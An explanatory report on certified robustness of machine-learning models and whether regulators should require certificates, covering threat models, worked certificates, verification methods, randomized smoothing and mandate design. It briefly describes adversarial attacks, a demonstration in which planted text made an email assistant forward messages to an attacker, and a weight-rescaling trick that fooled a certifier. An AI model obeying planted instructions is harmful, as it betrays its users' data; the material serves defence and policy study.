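# Certified robustness as a condition for deploying AI systems

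## What a robustness certificate says and what a mandate would have to fix

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a particular input, within a stated limit, can alter a machine-learning model's answer. Researchers developed certificates in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and chatbots are all vulnerable to them, and companies now build such models into cars, medical devices and office software. This raises the policy question of whether law or technical standards should require certificates before a system goes into wide use, or accept other evidence instead. The answer depends on what a certificate covers, and on several choices that the phrase "certified robustness" leaves open.

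### Adversarial examples and threat models

In the best-known case, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it "gibbon", though people see no difference. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes similar cases in audio and text. A speech recogniser transcribes a clip as "Cancel my meeting" when people hear "What is the time?", and swapping a few words for synonyms can change whether a program classifies a text as positive or negative. Physical attacks are also possible. Black and white stickers on a road sign can make a classifier misread it, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

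A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the system. It determines which attacks a defence should stop. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who can do little more than send it inputs and read the outputs. Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. A common l-infinity limit for images is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

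Such a limit is a proxy for changes a person would not notice, and real attackers need not stay within it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers used simple edits such as cropping, masking and blurring. Cropping changes many pixel values by much more than 8/255, so a certificate with that limit would not cover it.

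### Surviving attacks and having a guarantee

A developer can support a claim of robustness in two ways. One is to attack the model with the best available methods and report the share of test inputs on which it still answers correctly. Mangal and colleagues call this share empirical robust accuracy and note that it is only an upper bound on the true figure, since a better attack may succeed where earlier ones failed. This has happened repeatedly. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, as Vassilev and colleagues recount, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target.

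The other way is to prove that no attack within the limit works. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper otherwise critical of certification, describe ordinary defences as best responses to particular attacks, whereas a certified defence guarantees the absence of a whole family of attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. The guarantee does not cover attacks outside that family.

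### A certificate worked out by hand

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, a and b. It computes the score 3a + 4b − 5 and answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. At the point (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the answer is yes.

To change the answer, an attacker must lower the score from 8 to 0. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weights (3, 4). Their length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so one unit of movement lowers the score by at most 5, and the attacker must move the point at least 8/5 = 1.6 units. The shortest attack ends at (2.04, −0.28), where the score is 0. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that the same calculation works for any linear classifier. The shortest attack moves perpendicular to the boundary, and its length is the score divided by the length of the weights.

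The statement that no change shorter than 1.6 alters the answer at (3, 1) is a certificate. Its certified radius, the largest size of change it covers, is 1.6.

A neural network has no such simple formula. Mangal and colleagues note that deciding exactly whether any harmful change exists within a given distance is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. Practical certifiers therefore compute a safe underestimate. At (3, 1), a certifier that reported a radius of 1.2 would be cautious but sound, meaning that its guarantees are true, while one that reported 2 would be unsound. *Robust Privacy* (2026) separates deterministic methods, which give certainty within their limit, from probabilistic ones, whose guarantee may fail with a small probability that the user chooses in advance.

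A certificate's protection depends on the norm as well as the number. Suppose the attacker's limit applies to each coordinate separately, as in the l-infinity norm. Lowering both a and b by t lowers the score by 7t, so the answer flips at t = 8/7, or about 1.14. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 1.2 could therefore flip the answer despite the l2 certificate of 1.6. The gap between the two norms widens as the number of input values grows. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a detector of malicious network traffic at radii of 0.05 and 0.15. An attacker who may shift each feature by 0.05 can produce a change with an l2 length of up to 0.19 to 0.26, which those radii do not fully cover.

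### Certified answers can be wrong

The calculation did not use the right answer for (3, 1). If the right answer is "no", the certificate of 1.6 still holds, even though the classifier is wrong. Cullen and colleagues' main criticism of how researchers present certificates is that the radius is a bound on the distance to the nearest change of class, whether or not the predicted class is correct. Their extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same answer, which makes it certifiable everywhere but useless.

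An input that has already been tampered with can also carry a certificate. Suppose the true input was (1, 0), which scores −2 and gets a "no", and an attacker moved it to (3, 1), which gets a "yes" with a certified radius of 1.6. The certificate tells the owner that an attacker with a budget below 1.6 could not have produced this "yes" by moving an input that the model would have answered "no". It doesn't rule out this attack, because the true input lies about 2.24 away. The certificate's value therefore depends on how good the assumption about the attacker's budget is.

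For these reasons researchers grade a model over a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share that it classifies correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. Four invented test inputs for the same classifier show how the two measures differ.

| Input (a, b) | Score | Model's answer | Right answer | Certified radius (l2) |
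|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 8 | yes | yes | 1.6 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | yes | yes | 0.2 |
| (0, 0) | −5 | no | no | 1.0 |
| (2, 2) | 9 | yes | no | 1.8 |

Clean accuracy is 75%. Certified accuracy is 50% at a radius of 0.5 and 25% at a radius of 1.5. The largest certificate in the table is for the wrong answer, so it doesn't count toward certified accuracy. Abstentions don't count either, as *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* stresses. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same measure to models that take images and text and answer in text. If the certifier is sound, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's true robustness and empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound, and the gap between them can be large.

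### Narrow models and general-purpose assistants

Many of the systems that a mandate would reach are multimodal, meaning they take more than one kind of input. Each kind usually passes through its own encoder, a network that turns it into numbers, before the system combines the results. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, therefore write the threat model with a separate limit for each kind of input. A current assistant receives input through at least five channels: images, text, audio, retrieved documents, and the results of tools it calls, such as a web browser. The last two do not come from the user, and anyone who can publish a web page or send an email can plant instructions in them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a demonstration in which such text made an email assistant forward messages to an attacker.

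Research has covered these routes unevenly. Jain and colleagues tabulate 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks on a single kind of input can compromise multimodal models even when the other inputs are accurate, so developers cannot count on those inputs to correct the tampered one.

The system's purpose makes a large difference, though. A narrow embedded model, such as the classifier that reads road signs for a car, does one task inside a product and chooses from a fixed list of answers. A general-purpose assistant answers nearly any request in free text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness research was well defined for classifiers because the attacker's goal was clear, the permitted changes were limited, and accuracy on a test set gave a simple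 score. They argue that research on language models lacks all three.

Their argument about limits matters most for certification. A stop sign with a little noise on it is still a stop sign, so it makes sense to require the same answer for every image within a small distance of the original. An assistant that must never give instructions for a bomb has to refuse whatever the input looks like, so there is no original input to measure distance from, and researchers almost always let the attacker submit anything. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that a free-text model has a distribution of possible responses to each prompt, so it is hard to define even whether its output has changed.

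Some researchers hold that a flat ban on certain outputs should be easier to secure than correct classification, because context no longer matters. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, which makes such a ban hard to define and harder to test. Their reply seems right for open-ended assistants, but it has less force when a manufacturer confines a large multimodal model to one job with a short list of outputs. Such a product should probably be grouped with the narrow models, whatever its size.

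### Five things a mandate must fix

A rule that said only "systems must be certifiably robust" would specify almost nothing. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) criticize the EU's AI Act on similar grounds, because it requires an appropriate level of robustness without naming metrics or thresholds. They propose asking, for any system, what has to stay stable and under which changes. A mandate would have to settle both questions, as well as the pass mark, the kind of evidence required and who checks it.

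The guaranteed property is what must not change. For a road-sign classifier, it could be the label, or only that a stop sign is never classified as a speed-limit sign. Tamponi and colleagues show why the choice depends on use. A video filter for children should block some harmless films rather than let a harmful one through, while a shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. For an assistant, the property would have to be something like "no harmful output", which has no formal definition.

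The set of inputs covered also varies between similar systems. Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical image classifiers. One finds kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six adversarial attacks. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and was trained on Chinese data and tested on American patients. A certificate with a norm limit is relevant to the adversarial attacks but not to the change in patient population.

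A mandate cannot require a certificate for every conceivable input. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that no useful classifier is robust everywhere, since its answer has to change somewhere. A workable rule would name a test set, a norm, a radius and a minimum certified accuracy. Or it could require the product to check each input in use and abstain when the check fails, which Mangal and colleagues also count as certification. That second rule would also have to limit how often the product may abstain, because a car, for example, cannot abstain on most road signs.

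Most of the disagreement is over what kind of evidence to accept. According to Tamponi and colleagues, a technical report that the European standards bodies have adopted distinguishes formal methods, which yield proofs under restrictive assumptions, from statistical methods and from empirical methods, which rely on experiment and expert judgement.

A mandate would have to specify who checks a certificate, because the software that issues it can be wrong. Tobler and colleagues showed this with an existing certifier and an ordinary model for recognising handwritten digits, which had no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the model's real sensitivity to changes about the same but triggers a bug in the certifier. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial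 examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. A seller could use the same trick to pass off a fragile model as a robust one. Tobler and colleagues then built a new certifier with a machine-checked proof of its code, and a mandate would have to specify whether it requires such a proof or accepts the developer's own tool. A more basic obstacle with assistants is that companies update many of them without notice, so an outsider may not know which version is being tested, as Rando and colleagues point out.

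### Four positions

Four answers to the mandate question differ mainly over evidence:

- Require proofs. Developers would have to show certificates against a stated threat model, on the ground, which Mangal and colleagues defend as a matter of research and not of law, that only certification ends the contest between attack and defence.
- Require a statistical bound, an upper limit on how often the system fails on inputs drawn at random, as opposed to inputs that an attacker chooses.
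- Require adversarial testing, including red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. This position draws on the worry of Cullen and colleagues that certificates may amount to "security theater".
- Require guarantees about the surrounding system. Designers would assume that attacks on the model sometimes succeed and limit the damage, for instance, as Vassilev and colleagues suggest, by letting the model touch untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces.

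## How robustness certificates are computed

A rule that required proofs of robustness would have to specify which methods it accepts. Researchers use three main families. Exact search and bound propagation analyze how the network processes a whole set of inputs. Lipschitz methods bound how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Randomized smoothing replaces the model's answer on an input with its most common answer across noisy copies of that input, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

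### Exact search

A neural network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before and passes it through an activation function. The most common one in this research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Each ReLU is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of ons and offs the network reduces to a linear formula like the 3a + 4b − 5 of the hand-worked certificate. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is too many to check one by one even for 300 ReLUs.

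*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of that work. Its solver extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. The user specifies a set of inputs and a forbidden outcome, and the solver searches the set for an input that produces that outcome. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first lets their values violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a ReLU on and one with it off, only after repairing that ReLU five times. It also narrows the range of every variable as it runs, and a ReLU whose input is always positive or always negative needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

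The solver was tested on 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five inputs such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and scores five possible manoeuvres. For 42 of the networks, the solver proved that they never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It also found counterexamples to another property in 35 networks, but these turned out to be acceptable behaviour. The solver ran out of time on five of its checks.

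Most of these properties cover wide ranges of physical quantities, not small changes to one input. Exact search can therefore support safety requirements that don't involve an attacker, if someone can write them as inequalities. It is also complete, meaning that with enough time it returns either a proof or a counterexample.

### Bound propagation

A cheaper approach gives up the exact answer and computes a range that the output cannot leave. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons:

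- h1 = ReLU(a + b)
- h2 = ReLU(a − b)
- output = h1 + h2 − 1

The classifier answers "yes" if the output is positive. At the point (1, 0) the output is 1. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, then a lies in [0.9, 1.1] and b in [−0.1, 0.1].

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in each layer. Suppose a network computes ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b) − 1, where a lies in [0.9, 1.1] and b lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. Both a + b and a − b then lie in [0.8, 1.2], and the ReLUs don't change them because they are positive. Adding the two ranges and subtracting 1 gives an output range of [0.6, 1.4]. The true range is [0.8, 1.2], half as wide, because b cancels when the two terms are added.

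The slack comes from b. For the output to fall to 0.6, h1 and h2 would both have to equal 0.8, which would require b to be −0.1 and 0.1 at the same time. The output does not depend on b at all, since (a + b) + (a − b) − 1 = 2a − 1. The interval method does not account for this because it stores a separate range for each neuron and nothing about how the neurons depend on each other. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such methods "non-relational".

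The slack makes the certified radius smaller. If the attacker may change each input by up to t, the interval method gives a lower bound of 1 − 4t on the output, which is positive for t below 0.25. The true lowest output is 1 − 2t, which is positive for t below 0.5. The interval method would therefore certify an l-infinity radius half as large as the true one.

In deeper networks, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this effect in handwritten-digit recognition networks when they used intervals for some of the intermediate bounds. The output bounds moved by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by more than 700 in a six-layer one. The bounds were still true, but almost nothing can be certified with bounds that wide.

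CROWN, a tighter method, tracks formulas instead of ranges. It works backwards through the network, rewriting the output in terms of each earlier layer until only the inputs remain. In the example, this produces 2a − 1, which gives the exact range. CROWN has to approximate only when a ReLU is unstable, meaning on for some allowed inputs and off for others.

At the point (0.2, 0), the output is −0.6, so the answer is "no". If the attacker may change each input by up to 0.25, both a + b and a − b range from −0.3 to 0.7, so both ReLUs are unstable. CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU's graph over this range, so its height is 0.7(z + 0.3) at an incoming value z. Adding the upper lines for the two neurons and subtracting 1 gives 1.4a − 0.58. The largest allowed a is 0.45, so CROWN's upper bound on the output is 0.05. The interval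 method's bound is 0.4. Both bounds are above zero, so neither method can certify the "no", although the true maximum is −0.1.

The lower line passes through zero and may have any slope from 0 to 1. Every slope in this range gives a valid bound, but some give tighter bounds than others. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tuned the slopes by gradient steps, the same technique that trains networks. LeCates and Wu (2026) report in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that this version, α-CROWN, underlies the top two tools in the past two international verification competitions.

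### Splitting into cases and bounding each

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines these bounds with the case-splitting of exact search. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual procedure. The tool first attacks the model, because one successful attack disproves robustness. If the attack fails, it computes bounds once for the whole set of inputs. If those are inconclusive, it divides the problem into smaller cases, bounds each, and keeps dividing until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. If it runs out of time first, it reports the result as unknown.

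In the example, the tool could split first on the sign of a + b:

- If a + b is negative, h1 is zero and the output is at most −0.3. This case is proved.
- If a + b is zero or more, h1 equals a + b exactly, but the upper line for h2 still leaves a bound of 0.05. The tool splits again, on the sign of a − b.
  - If a − b is zero or more, the output is 2a − 1, at most −0.1.
  - If a − b is negative, the output is a + b − 1, at most −0.3.

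The output is negative in every case, so the "no" is certified, and the largest of the three bounds, −0.1, is the true maximum.

The β in the tool's name refers to an improvement introduced in *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The bound of −0.3 in the first case comes from the point (0.45, −0.25), where a + b is 0.2. That point lies outside the case, which requires a + b to be negative, but ordinary CROWN cannot take this condition into account. *Beta-CROWN* adds the condition to the formula with a multiplier, β. Here the extra term is −β(a + b). It is positive throughout the case, so the result is still a valid upper bound, and negative at points where a + b is positive, so it lowers the formula's value there. With β = 0.7 the bound falls from −0.3 to −0.44. Any β of zero or more gives a valid bound, and the tool tunes β along with the slopes. Tighter bounds mean fewer splits,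 and the multipliers also reveal combinations of cases that no input can satisfy.

Splitting can greatly change the result. Wang and colleagues tested a digit classifier on 200 images at an l-infinity limit of 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. CROWN alone certified 1% of the images, taking about 0.1 seconds per image. Adding splitting and the β multipliers raised this to 70.5% on the same network, at about 21 seconds per image. Attacks showed that the certified share could not exceed 76.5%. A rule that sets a minimum certified accuracy would therefore partly test the certifier, and a developer could fail with one tool and pass with another.

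Bound propagation works best for l-infinity limits, where the allowed inputs form a box. Under an l2 limit they form a ball, and the results are looser. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) attributes this to the straight-line approximations, which must hold over the whole box that surrounds the ball. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, the corners of that box are about 55 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

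All the methods in this family require the network's weights and full structure, and every operation in the network must have a known linear bound. An outside inspector would therefore need the model itself or have to trust the developer's own run. The guarantee is certain, except that, as LeCates and Wu note, current tools use floating-point arithmetic and do not account for rounding.

### Lipschitz bounds

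The certificate for 3a + 4b − 5 divided the score by the most it could change per unit of movement, which makes it a Lipschitz certificate. A Lipschitz bound K extends this to a whole network, guaranteeing that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most K × d. If a classifier answers according to the sign of its output, the answer cannot change within a distance equal to the size of the output divided by K. For more than two classes, the certifier breaks the problem into two-way decisions and takes the smallest radius (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026, *LipNeXt*).

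The hard part is finding a K that is both valid and small. The standard method computes the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input, and multiplies these numbers together. A ReLU never stretches a change, so it contributes a factor of 1. The product is always a valid bound, but it can be far larger than the smallest valid K.

Suppose the first layer of a two-layer network multiplies input a by 10 and input b by 0.1, and the second multiplies a by 0.1 and b by 10. Each layer can stretch some change tenfold, so the product of the layers' bounds is 100. But the second layer shrinks whatever the first stretches, so for positive inputs the network returns its input unchanged, and its true bound is 1. A radius certified with the product would be a hundredth of the one the true bound gives. The product is accurate only if the worst directions of all the layers line up, which becomes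 less likely as layers are added.

Orthogonal layers largely remove this problem. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths, so it has no worst direction, and a stack of such matrices has a bound of exactly 1. In the small network from the bound-propagation example, the first layer turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). This lengthens every change by √2, so the layer is an orthogonal matrix apart from a constant factor. The output weights stretch a change by at most another √2, which makes K = 2. At (1, 0) the output is 1, so the certified l2 radius is 0.5, which equals the true distance to the nearest input classified "no".

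An ordinary training step leaves an orthogonal weight matrix no longer orthogonal, so earlier methods trained an unrestricted matrix and converted it into an orthogonal one with computationally intensive operations such as matrix inversion. Hu and colleagues instead move the weights directly along the set of orthogonal matrices. They use an approximation that takes little compute for each small step and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the training data, which let them train models with more than a billion parameters.

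The method also restricts the design of the network. Attention, which transformer models use to relate the parts of an input to each other, has no straightforward Lipschitz bound, so Hu and colleagues leave it out. They also prove that a standard image filter acting on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and does nothing else, except perhaps reverse its sign. Their network therefore mixes neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of its features sideways, up or down. Most of today's assistants rely on attention, so a rule that accepted only Lipschitz certificates would force their developers to choose a different architecture.

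Computing K requires the weights, but the developer does this only once per model. Each certificate then takes one run of the model and one division. Cullen and colleagues report that Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing, though they work with fewer architectures and often produce smaller radii. The guarantee is deterministic, and because K holds everywhere, a classifier can also abstain on inputs near its decision boundary so that any two inputs within a chosen distance get the same answer unless it abstains on at least one of them.

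### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier and needs no information about the inside of the model. The smoothed classifier returns the answer that the original classifier is most likely to give when random noise is added to the input. The noise is drawn separately for each input value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Other researchers proposed the method first, with looser guarantees, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight one.

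Let p be the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. If p is above one half, no change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

in the l2 norm can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It gives the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off a share p of a bell curve. For p = 0.84 it is about 1, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 0.5. For p = 0.5 it is zero, since a tied vote certifies nothing. This formula treats all the losing answers as a single opponent. When the losing votes are spread over several classes, Cohen and colleagues' general formula uses the runner-up's share and gives a larger radius.

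The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and an attacker who moves the input moves the whole cloud. The only known fact about the original classifier is that it gives the winning answer for a share p of the first cloud. The certificate must therefore hold even if the classifier's answers are arranged so that the winning answer loses votes fastest as the cloud moves. Cohen and colleagues show that in this worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction of travel separates the winning answer from the others. For a share p of the cloud to lie on the winning side, the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the input. This distance is the certified radius, because more than half of the cloud stays on the winning side until its centre reaches the boundary. Since a classifier can have such a boundary, no method that uses only the vote shares can certify a larger radius.

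The formula is also a Lipschitz certificate. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ for each unit the input moves, and dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives the same radius. Smoothing therefore turns a model with no usable Lipschitz bound into one whose bound is known in advance.

### What a vote can certify

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample of votes. Cohen and colleagues use a small first batch to guess the winning answer and a larger second batch to find a lower limit for p that has only a small, preset chance of being wrong. If this limit is one half or less, the certifier abstains.

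Suppose σ is 0.5, the permitted error rate is 0.001, and all n votes in the second batch agree. If the true share were p, the chance of this result would be pⁿ. The lower limit on p is the value at which this chance equals 0.001, which is 0.001^(1/n).

- With 100 votes the limit is 0.933, Φ⁻¹ of which is 1.5, and the radius is about 0.75.
- With 10,000 votes the limit is 0.9993, Φ⁻¹ of which is 3.2, and the radius is about 1.6.

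A hundred times as many votes only doubles the radius, and 100,000 votes would raise it only to about 1.9. The radius also drops from 1.6 to about 1.1 if just 100 of the 10,000 votes go to other answers.

The error rate of 0.001 is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise makes the certifier overstate the radius. It isn't the attacker's chance of success, which is zero within any correctly stated radius. A product that issued 10,000 certificates at this rate could be expected to issue up to ten faulty ones.

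In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) draw random points from the attacker's permitted region to estimate the range of each neuron, then use these narrower ranges in bound propagation. They certify perturbations up to 3.6 times as large as worst-case methods do, with at least 99% confidence. However, random points can miss a rare input that a determined attacker would find. Smoothing samples only the noise it adds, and its theorem covers every attack point within the radius. A mandate that accepted "probabilistic certificates" would have to specify which kind it accepts.

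Smoothing requires only the ability to send inputs to the model and read its answers, so an outside laboratory could run it without seeing the weights. The certificate applies to the voting procedure, not the original model, so a company that shipped the model without the vote would be selling an uncertified product. The vote also requires answers that can match exactly, as a road-sign classifier's labels can. An assistant's free-text replies to noisy copies of the same prompt will usually differ in wording.

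In everyday use, the product can take fewer votes because it needs only the winner, not a radius. On a large set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise the abstention rate by moving an input to where the vote is nearly tied, without leaving the certified radius. Forcing a car's classifier to abstain might itself be a successful attack.

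The radii are also smaller than they may look. Cohen and colleagues point out that an l2 radius of 1.0 covers a change of 8/255 to each of 1,000 pixels. Under the common l-infinity limit, an attacker can change every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by that amount, which moves the image an l2 distance of about 12.

### Why training usually has to change

A developer can rarely add a certificate to a finished model, mainly because ordinary models are not robust. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) observes that for a standard network, the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example is mostly close to zero. A sound certifier can therefore guarantee robustness only within a very small distance of most inputs.

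The certification method affects how a network has to be trained. Bound propagation may fail to certify a robust network because its bounds are too loose. Developers therefore add a penalty for loose bounds to the training objective, which steers the network toward weights that are easier to analyse. Lipschitz methods require the layers to stay orthogonal or nearly so throughout training.

Smoothing works with any network, but the original classifier has to recognise noisy inputs. In an image with thousands of values, almost none of the noisy copies lie close to the original, so they are unlike anything in the training data of a model trained only on clean photographs. Its votes are split among different answers, and the certificate is small or is for the wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by training on images with the same noise level, σ, that the vote will use, so the developer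 must choose σ before training. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so fewer images get the right answer at small radii.

A certification rule would therefore affect developers long before an inspector saw the finished product. A small embedded classifier may need one more training run, while a general-purpose assistant could need to be retrained entirely. The demands on developers and inspectors differ by method as follows.

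| | Exact search and bound propagation | Lipschitz bounds | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model must satisfy | Every operation has a known exact rule or linear bound | Every layer has a known limit on stretching | It returns one answer from a fixed list |
| Access needed | Weights and full structure | Weights and full structure, once per model | Inputs and answers only |
| Guarantee | Certain, apart from rounding | Certain, apart from rounding | Holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9% |
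| Most natural norm | l-infinity | l2 | l2 |
| Work per certificate | From one pass to hours of search, possibly with no result | One run of the model and a division | Hundreds to 100,000 runs of the model |
| Usual change to training | Penalty for loose bounds | Orthogonal or near-orthogonal layers | Noise added to training inputs |
| What carries the certificate | The network itself | The network itself | The network together with the vote |

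## The case for requiring proofs of robustness

The case for requiring proofs rests largely on the poor record of other evidence. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine uncertified defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them worked by obscuring the gradient, the signal that tells an attacker which way to change an input, but left the adversarial examples in place. New attacks that worked around this broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. The inventors had tested their defences, but not against attacks designed to get past them. Defences for language models have since had a similar record.

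Mangal and colleagues point out that robust accuracy measured by attacking a model depends on the date of the test and the attacks used. This matters more to a regulator than to a researcher, because a carmaker's model that passes a robustness test this year may still be on the road in ten years, when attackers have better methods. A proof does not go out of date in this way, since it also covers future attacks within its limit.

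### From one input to a whole product

A certificate covers one input, but a regulator needs to know how a product will perform on all the inputs it receives. Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two. If a model's certified accuracy at some radius is 70% over the whole population of ordinary inputs, it will answer at least 70% of them correctly however an attacker alters them, provided each change stays within the radius.

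The theorem assumes that a permitted change never alters the right answer, and that inputs with different right answers lie at least twice the radius apart. If a true "no" lies at 0 on a line and a true "yes" at 1, an attacker who can move each by 0.6 can move both to 0.5, where no classifier can get both right. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that standard datasets do keep their classes far enough apart, and conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in principle. They also cite a proof that, for such data, a perfectly accurate function exists whose robustness a simple Lipschitz check measures exactly. They concede that training a network to approximate this function may be hard, and today's certified models do give up accuracy.

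In practice a regulator would measure certified accuracy on a test set. With 10,000 inputs drawn at random, a standard inequality gives 99% confidence that certified accuracy across the population is no more than 1.5 percentage points below the measured figure. The guarantee against attackers therefore depends partly on the assumption that ordinary inputs in deployment come from the same population as the test set, which would no longer hold if, for example, the patient population changed.

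### Why small changes matter

Critics say that certificates address the wrong problem, an argument Mangal and colleagues make in full. They expected the number of papers on adversarial robustness to pass 8,000 by 2024, yet companies still deploy vulnerable models and few use certified defences. A norm limit can also look too weak, because real attackers may crop or rotate an image, and too strong, because it assumes an attacker who controls every pixel.

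Mangal and colleagues answer that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. If invisible noise changes a model's answer, the model must be relying on something that has no meaning for people. They compare such a model to a classifier that labels a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball. More data and larger models have not removed the problem, since adversarial examples are unlike ordinary training data. A model that cannot withstand invisible changes also cannot withstand any wider set of changes that includes them. Failing this test could therefore reasonably disqualify a product, although passing it would not be enough for approval.

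The same methods extend to some larger changes, such as rotating a photograph by a few degrees. A certifier can treat the angle as the quantity the attacker controls and prove that the answer stays the same for every angle up to a limit. Nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person" that would cover all such changes. A developer could train a second network to judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks together, and a certificate that relied on the second would be unsound.

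Mangal and colleagues say less about the objection that the limit is too strong. A proof against an attacker who controls every pixel also covers one who controls only a few, as long as the changes stay within the limit. But the developer may sacrifice accuracy to stop attacks that nobody could carry out. A sticker on a road sign changes a small area by a large amount, so it falls outside a small l-infinity limit. Mangal and colleagues' argument supports requiring a certificate as one of several conditions of approval.

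It is also uncertain how much a robust model improves the product around it, a question Mangal and colleagues call relatively unexplored. They cite studies of machines that steer by camera, in which more accurate vision models allowed stronger safety proofs for the whole machine. Models trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on the inputs where their answers were stable. This is encouraging, but it is only a correlation from a small body of work, and a regulator would want better evidence before imposing the cost of certification on a whole industry.

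### Proposals to require proofs of AI safety

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that developers should have to prove much more than that a label is stable. They propose a rule modelled on drug approval. Before deploying a potentially harmful AI system, a developer would have to prove that it meets safety standards agreed on by society. Each program would carry a machine-checkable proof, and makers of powerful chips would have to ensure that their hardware ran only programs with such a proof.

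Proponents rely on proofs because checking a proof is mechanical and takes little computation, even when finding it is very hard. No system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. A regulator could therefore accept a proof from an AI system it did not trust at all.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing today's neural networks in deployed products because they consider the networks' inner workings too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI tools would then rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs attached. For a road-sign classifier, someone would have to extract a conventional program that recognises signs as well as the network does, which is far more demanding than certifying the network's robustness. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, favours using AI to build verified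 software but thinks that building such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

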